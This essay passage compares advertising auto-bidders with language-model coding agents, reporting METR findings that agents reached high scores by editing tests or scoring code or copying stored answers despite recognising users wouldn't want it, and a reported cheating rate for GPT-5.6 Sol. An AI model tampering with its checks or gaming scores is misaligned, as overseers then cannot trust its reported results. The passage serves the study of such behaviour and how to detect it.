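AI agents built on language models can interfere with a score in ways that no auto-bidder can. METR, a nonprofit research group, tests such agents on software and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got very high scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding the stored answers used to check their work. The models could recognise that users wouldn't want this, and when asked, they rejected cheating as a strategy.

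METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by the time a person needs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and their review could have softened it but probably didn't make it harsher.

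The contrast comes partly from what each system can do. An auto-bidder can only set prices, so it can raise its score only by buying different ads. A coding agent can read files, write programs and run them, so if the scoring code is within reach, the agent can edit it with the same skills it uses for the task. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an agent that does this is tampering with its reward function. An agent that copies a stored answer leaves the scoring process alone, so it is gaming the score, as the bidder does.

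To replace a test, the agent must also combine several steps. It has to find the test, work out what would pass and write the change. Some bidders plan in a limited way, by spreading a budget over the day or timing the ads that one person sees, but each step in their plans is just another bid.

The largest difference is that METR's models seem to represent the gap between the score and what the user wanted, since they could describe it, and an auto-bidder has no comparable ability. A model that condemns cheating when asked may not have considered the matter while it was cheating, but its answer shows that the distinction was available to it. If a bidder favours brand searches, the advertiser can conclude that the score was wrong. The score may again be wrong when a model cheats, but there is also the question of why the model acted against a wish it could recognise.

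The two cases are more alike in how people judge the results, since both rely on a convenient proxy. Software tests, like reports of credited sales, give quick results, while an expert may need hours to read a program and decide whether it does what the user needs.

In both cases, the overseer may also be relying on the same score that the system maximises. A manager who judged Yahoo's bidders by credited conversions would have had no reason to prefer either. Counting every passed test as a success would have made GPT-5.6 Sol's task length more than 20 times higher than counting cheating as failure. METR saw the problem because it looked for cheating instead of relying on the scores. An advertiser can do the equivalent by running a holdout test that counts every sale, credited or not.

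The bidder's missing counterfactual is a problem for some other agents, but not all. In METR's software tasks, a person can in principle inspect the work and decide whether it is correct. But if a company has an agent contact its subscribers and scores it on how many of them renew, the agent can do well by contacting people who were going to renew anyway. Every message could be honest and well written, so the company would need a holdout test to detect the problem, because inspecting the agent's work would not reveal it.

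Yahoo's researchers could redirect a bidder by changing its objective, because the bidder could raise the new score only by buying ads. Better tests alone would not be enough for an agent that can edit its tests, because it could edit the new ones too. Its overseers must also prevent it from changing the scoring process.

Auto-bidders also provide little evidence about whether more capable systems game their scores more. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm can exploit even a slight error in the specification through an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would never find. With credited sales, the error can be large and the solution is simple, so a weak algorithm can find it too. Comparing bidders with more and less training would test whether better prediction widens the gap between credited and incremental sales. It couldn't show whether a more capable system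 would start to tamper with its score, because none of the bidders would be able to.
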